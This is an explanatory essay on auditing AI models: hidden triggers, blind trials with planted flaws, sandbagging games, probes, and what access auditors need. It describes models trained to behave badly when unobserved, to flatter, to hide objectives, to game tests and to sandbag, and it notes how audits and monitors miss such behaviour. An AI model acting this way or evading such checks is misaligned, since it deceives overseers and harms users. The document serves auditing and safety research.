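Someone who wants to hide a trigger can train the model not to respond to inputs that almost match it, and the Microsoft scanner may miss such triggers. The evidence from planted triggers therefore comes mostly from opponents who didn't try very hard to hide them.

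An audit can also miss a trigger whose meaning is obvious. Kane and colleagues trained five copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to misbehave in different ways when told in the system prompt that nobody would review the responses. For example, one left out warnings about clear dangers, and another did only part of its task. Each had a matching control model without the fault. The researchers then tried ten standard attacks on every model and generated 100 responses per attack. Five of the attacks supplied the opening words of the model's response, and five asked it to play a character other than an assistant. The hidden fault showed up about as often in the controls as in the faulty models.

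One sentence about unreviewed responses would have exposed all five. An auditor who can write a system prompt, as many API customers can, might well think of varying what the prompt says about oversight. The attacks failed because they tried to push the model out of its usual role and didn't recreate the condition that mattered.

Kane and colleagues also discuss a failure that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. None of their own test prompts elicited this, but a large automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues, which kept refining its prompts, had found some that did. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. How much this proves depends on how good the search is.

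An auditor should therefore use some of its queries to test a list of plausible conditions, and count conditions as well as queries. Suppose the institute thinks there is a 60% chance that any trigger in the medicine assistant is one of 200 conditions it can name, such as the user's language, a claim to be a nurse, or a statement that nobody is checking. If each condition sets off the failure reliably, 200 queries, one per condition, give the institute a 60% chance of finding the trigger. A thousand random messages would have a 1% chance if the trigger occurred in one message in 100,000. The 60% figure depends on the institute's judgment. Srivastava's bounds don't, because they deliberately assume that judgment is useless.

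Some failures depend on conditions that don't exist yet when the audit takes place. If a new painkiller goes on sale in September and the assistant confuses it with an older one, the questions the institute asked in March could have revealed the mistake only by luck.

### What monitoring after release adds

Monitoring samples from real use, so each conversation it checks has a chance δ of containing the trigger, compared with ε for each test. In the example where one real message in ten contains the trigger, a monitor would probably find the failure within a few dozen conversations. Even if only one real conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, a provider that automatically scores every medicine conversation would have a 95% chance of catching a failure within 300,000 conversations, or about 43 minutes. The provider doesn't need to know what the trigger is, as long as the monitor can detect a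 dangerous answer.

Recognising a failure is harder at this scale. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, the assistant gives 100 dangerous answers a day. If the scorer wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, and a pharmacist would have to read about 100 flagged answers to find each dangerous one. Users who know a secret trigger and like what it does won't report it, and the answers they get may look ordinary, so the scorer may miss them.

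A monitor can give an earlier warning by tracking the mix of questions as well as the answers. If questions about small children become more common than in the institute's March sample, the institute can test the model on more of them before relying on its old failure rate again. It needs the provider's logs for this, or at least a count of questions by topic.

Otherwise, monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, the provider may be able to warn the user and fix the assistant before many others are hurt. If an agent controls hospital equipment, its first failure might be a disaster. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) says that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method in conventional safety engineering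 can show this through black-box testing alone. By the zero-failure formula, showing it would take three billion queries without a failure, equal to 300 days of the assistant's medicine conversations. For such systems, Srivastava recommends adding built-in limits, safeguards during training, and inspection of the model's internals. Inspection avoids the trigger bounds if it is accurate enough.

The DeepMind review also warns that tests won't stay reliable, because a sufficiently stealthy model will defeat the tests designed to detect stealth. It criticises DeepMind for having no way to notice when that happens. Records from real use can help auditors notice, for failures that users or scorers can see. If volunteers keep sending the institute a kind of dangerous answer that its own tests never produce, and the way the volunteers were recruited can't explain the difference, the institute should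 stop relying on those tests and find out what the volunteers' conversations contain that the tests don't.

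## How well do auditors do in blind trials, and what does more access add?

The institute could test its search team by planting failures for it to find. Several groups have run larger blind trials of this kind on both simple prediction models and language models, and some gave auditors far more access than the institute has.

### Flaws planted in stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Their models take 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness, and predict either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model for each outcome, from logistic regression to neural networks. They then made three flawed copies of each of these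 eight clean models by changing the output in one of three ways:

- predicting too low a risk for a subgroup, for example patients over 75 with an irregular heartbeat
- reversing the effect of an established risk factor
- making the risk jump up or down at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke

The models predict the log-odds of the outcome, meaning the logarithm of its odds. The subgroup and jump flaws each move the log-odds by 1, which would turn a 50% risk into 27% or 73%.

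The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could request exact predictions for any patients it invented but could not see the models' weights. Its instructions described the three kinds of problem without saying that anyone had planted one. It audited each of the 32 models three times. Before the first audit, Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its reports.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed risk factors. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the 72 audits count as only 24 independent trials, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

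A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them. But the instructions had told Astra the kinds of flaw too, so the trial doesn't show whether Astra would notice a kind that nobody had mentioned.

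### Too many complaints

Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports against the models, and 60% of those failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance, though they had expected at most 10% to fail. For a jump or a subgroup, the test required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds, and many of the reports described smaller effects.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
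|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Liu and Yang chose the categories for failed reports after seeing the results, so the split between them is less reliable than the overall 60%.

The number of problems an audit reports is a poor guide to whether the model has a planted flaw. Of the 24 audits of clean models, 21 reported at least one problem, and audits of clean models listed more problems on average (17.3) than audits of flawed ones (10.0). The order of the list is more useful. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. But a clean model's list also has a first problem, and in 11 of the clean-model audits the program couldn't find that problem in the model at all. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each claim with further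 queries before a person reads it.

Each audit also had to produce a formula that imitates the model. Astra's formulas had an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect imitation. An analyst's formulas averaged 0.959 but were simpler, with 42 terms compared with a median of 128 for Astra's. Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks with the weights available, and the average R² rose only from 0.947 to 0.951.

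This small gain was in how well Astra could describe a network. It isn't evidence about whether weights help to find faults, because neither network had a planted flaw. In the flawed copies, the flaw was in the software that returned the predictions, so the weights wouldn't have shown it.

An accurate description of a model can also be a poor guide to the world. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that a doctor wouldn't expect. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs.

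### Why language models are harder

With 25 inputs, there are only 300 possible pairs and 2,300 groups of three, so a program can try them all. That isn't possible with medicine questions, which can contain almost anything.

Astra also got far more from each request than the institute does. It made a median of 12 calls to its tool per audit, but one call could return predictions for a whole table of invented patients. Each prediction was an exact number with no randomness, so two predictions were enough to measure the effect of changing one input for a given patient. By contrast, if mentioning a liver condition raised the assistant's failure rate from 1% to 3%, the institute would need about 760 answers to each version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

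The planted flaws were large, and those limited to a subgroup affected 6% to 13% of patients. The models also could not detect an audit, and none of the flaws depended on a rare trigger.

### Language models with something to hide

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered this objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the true success rate could be from about 19% to 99%. The same teams couldn't repeat the audit because they now knew the answer.

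Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the investigator, because it can start each investigation afresh. They made 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. The behaviors include flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. Extra training made the models much less likely to admit to these behaviors.

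The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the success rate over 16 runs on each model. In the rows marked with an asterisk, another model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing a raw text* | 58.0% |
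| Writing the user's next message* | 53.2% |
| Starting the response with words the auditor chose* | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools change the format of the conversation and don't require the weights. They helped only when another model wrote the prompts. When the investigator wrote its own, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with ordinary chat. A commercial chat service may not allow these format changes, so the first row is the closest to the institute's situation.

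One behavior depended on the user's employer. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and tools that used the model's activations did not help. But when the model had to write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on this and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Asking a model to imagine its own users may help auditors find conditions they would not have thought to test.

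Access to activations helped on some models and hurt on others. Five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The same tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training. No tool of any kind raised the rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had the stronger training and had learned from example conversations.

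More access can make an auditor perform worse by giving it false leads. Pushing a model's activations toward honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on them. In other cases, the investigator misread genuine evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features correctly pointed to the format of these problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may do better with the same tools.

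Every one of the 56 models had a hidden behavior, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behavior in a model that had none.

### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, here by doing badly on a test. One team, mostly from AISI, prepared two models that sandbagged on some tests and three that did not. The team was allowed to give any of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

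The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. This time it classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging every model.

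Permission to train did help auditors measure what a model can do. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging, and can use the score after training as the better measure.

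The training had to use examples from the same test, because training on tests where the models were not sandbagging didn't restore their performance. An auditor who suspects a hidden ability therefore needs correct examples of it. Sandbagging that a model adopts for its own reasons may also be harder to train away than the artificial kind in this trial. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice round, and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

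### Yes-or-no answers

The trials compare whole sets of tools, but an auditor deciding what access to ask for needs to know what each kind of output would add. A bare decision is the least informative kind. If the provider's triage tool outputs only "refer" or "don't refer", the institute can measure how often the tool refers men and women, but can't distinguish a patient who just passed the cut-off from one who passed it easily.

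An auditor who can move the cut-off learns more. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) does this with logit bias, a setting that some services offer. It adds a number chosen by the customer to the model's score for a given word before the model picks its answer.

Suppose a model assigns "yes" a 70% chance of being correct, which is 0.85 in log-odds. If the auditor subtracts 0.41, the log-odds of 60%, the result is still positive and the model answers "yes". Subtracting 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, makes the result negative, and the model answers "no". The two answers show that the hidden probability is between 60% and 80%. Seven queries would locate it to within one percentage point.

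Plaud and colleagues show that one query per question is enough if the auditor only wants to judge the model's probabilities as a whole. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's probability for "yes" and the truth, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each question, the auditor draws a cut-off T at random between 0 and 1, learns whether the probability reaches it, and records

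- 2(1 − T) if the correct answer is yes and the probability is below T
- 2T if the correct answer is no and the probability is at or above T
- 0 otherwise

When the probability is 70% and the correct answer is yes, only cut-offs between 0.7 and 1 produce a penalty, and the average penalty is 0.09, exactly the squared gap, (1 − 0.7)². Not seeing the probabilities adds some random error, with a standard deviation of at most 0.018 over 1,000 questions.

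Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is harder to measure from one-bit answers. By the rates Plaud and colleagues derive, halving the estimate's error takes 32 times as many questions with one-bit answers and eight times as many with full probabilities. They don't know whether a better one-bit method exists.

The answers were also used to correct overconfidence in four small open models. One query per question gave more than 98% of the improvement from using full probabilities. These methods work only for questions with two possible answers, and only if the service offers a setting like logit bias.

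### Probabilities

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) measured how many queries richer outputs save. The audited models predict whether a person has a high income, and the auditor tested whether their rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than five percentage points. The auditor queried the model about people in random order and stopped when the evidence was strong enough or after 4,000 queries. The table shows the average number of queries over 20 audits of one model on each dataset.

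| Dataset and true gap | Decisions | Probabilities | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California survey, 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult dataset, 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

The fall from 2,157 queries to 708 in the log-odds column comes from a change in what the auditor tests, not from extra information about the model, because anyone who has a probability can calculate its log-odds. With decisions, the auditor compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. With probabilities or log-odds, the auditor compares the two groups' averages, using a different limit for probabilities than for log-odds.

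Pitsiorlas and colleagues call these proxy audits, and a proxy can give the wrong answer. Suppose a triage tool refers anyone who scores above 50%. It gives every man 52%, half the women 94% and the other half 10%. Both groups average 52%, so there is no gap between the averages, yet the tool refers all the men and half the women.

Richer outputs also didn't help consistently when the auditor compared only people who really had high incomes. On one California model, the audit needed an average of 2,711 decisions or 1,060 probabilities to clear the model, while the log-odds version mostly ended without a verdict. On the Adult dataset, where the true gaps were closer to the limit, all three versions usually ended without a verdict.

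Probabilities are most useful when an auditor is looking for something rare and specific. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain dangerous sentence, the institute would need about three million responses for a 95% chance of seeing it, but could calculate the sentence's probability directly from the probabilities of its words. A dangerous dose is harder to check this way, because the assistant could express it in countless ways and the institute would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. The hourly checks on commercial endpoints showed that log-probabilities also reveal small changes to a model that its text would not.

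### Weights and activations

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe what an auditor can do with a model's weights. The auditor can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and can study how the model arrives at an answer. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use them to improve a hostile prompt step by step. For some triggers, gradients could show whether a guess is getting closer, even if the model's visible response doesn't change until the whole trigger is correct.

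With enough access, the auditor can also test parts of the system separately. If the medicine assistant refuses a dangerous request, the institute can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. An auditor who can switch off the filter can find out by sending the request again.

Activations allow an auditor to look for a trigger's effect inside the model, using a simple classifier called a probe. Probes make mistakes, but Srivastava shows how to correct for them. Suppose a probe flags 90% of conversations that contain the trigger and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 10% of real conversations contain the trigger, the probe will flag 18% of all conversations. The auditor can recover the true share with

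p = (q − f) / (s − f)

where q is the share flagged, f is the false-alarm rate and s is the share of triggers the probe catches. Here that gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80, or 10%.

The difference s − f measures the probe's quality, and the number of conversations needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(s − f)². A probe that flags 60% of triggers and 40% of everything else has a quality of 0.2, so it needs about 16 times as many conversations as a probe with a quality of 0.8.

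The limits on black-box tests grew worse as the trigger became rarer in the test set, but the limit for the auditor with the probe doesn't depend on that rarity. The comparison is uneven, though, because the auditor with the probe also gets a sample of real conversations. A black-box auditor with the same sample would meet the trigger as often as users do. The probe itself adds the ability to notice a trigger when the response looks ordinary.

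The correction also works poorly for rare triggers. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the trigger, the first probe raises more than 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches. The auditor would need about 1.4 billion conversations to make the random error as small as the share it is trying to measure. It would also have to know the false-alarm rate with the same precision.

Srivastava's estimate of the total harm contains an error. In the first example, if every conversation with the trigger does harm and no others do, the true risk is 10%, but the formula gives about 1.2%. The paper's recommended sample sizes depend on this formula, so an auditor shouldn't use them. An auditor who can recognise harm in a sample of real conversations can count it without a probe.

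All of this assumes the auditor knows how accurate the probe is on the model being tested. In the sandbagging trial, a probe correctly pointed to one of the models that were sandbagging, but harmless habits such as using double negatives also triggered it. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary models would have been badly wrong for models with those habits.

### Training records

Records of how a provider built and tested a model can explain a failure. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to such material, including code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the provider's own test results. If the institute found that the training data contained a table with wrong conversions from grains to milligrams, it would know which questions to ask next and what the provider should fix.

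An auditor who can see the training data can also check whether it included the institute's questions and their correct answers. If it did, the assistant may have memorised them, which would make a good result worthless. The auditor can't easily establish this from the answers alone, since a memorised answer looks the same as one the model worked out. The provider's own test results might show that the provider knew about a failure before release, which matters for deciding who is to blame.

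Records can't replace tests of the finished model, but they can help an auditor decide what to test.

### How much access should an auditor get?

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box and outside-the-box access when the stakes call for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur prefer black-box audits but agree that they are not always enough. Such audits can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and they may not provide the evidence an injured person needs in court.

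The two papers differ more on how much access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur would start with black-box access and add only what a particular test requires, such as log-probabilities. They argue that the same black-box audit can work on many systems, that it protects trade secrets, and that auditors covering many systems can't study each one's full training process. This approach works well if the auditor can state its question in advance. The institute can say how it would measure a rate of dangerous doses, so it can say what access it needs. An auditor looking for a behavior that nobody has described can't specify its needs in advance, so it has a better case for broad access from the start.

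In the blind trials, training the models restored abilities that prompting had failed to bring out, which is a strong argument for letting auditors train a model when they test it for dangerous abilities. But reading activations often gave auditors nothing they could use. An auditor who asks for a model's weights should be able to show, on models with planted flaws, that their methods find more with access to the weights than without it.

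Auditors can use a model's weights without taking a copy, which weakens the security objection to giving them access. Casper and colleagues describe a system that lets auditors run any analysis they like on the provider's computers but doesn't let them copy the model. They also suggest secure rooms and legal penalties for leaks. They want auditors to publish what access they had, because finding no problems after a month with the weights means something different from finding none after 1,000 queries.

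### Access by law and by agreement

The European Commission has the strongest powers described so far. It has the right to ask to inspect and change a running system, which could come close to the arrangement Casper and colleagues describe, depending on what it asks for. An institute with an ordinary customer account doesn't have this right.

Other auditors depend on agreements with providers, and the terms vary. AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, while METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results on GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor that relies on such an agreement should say who could have changed or blocked its report, as METR did.
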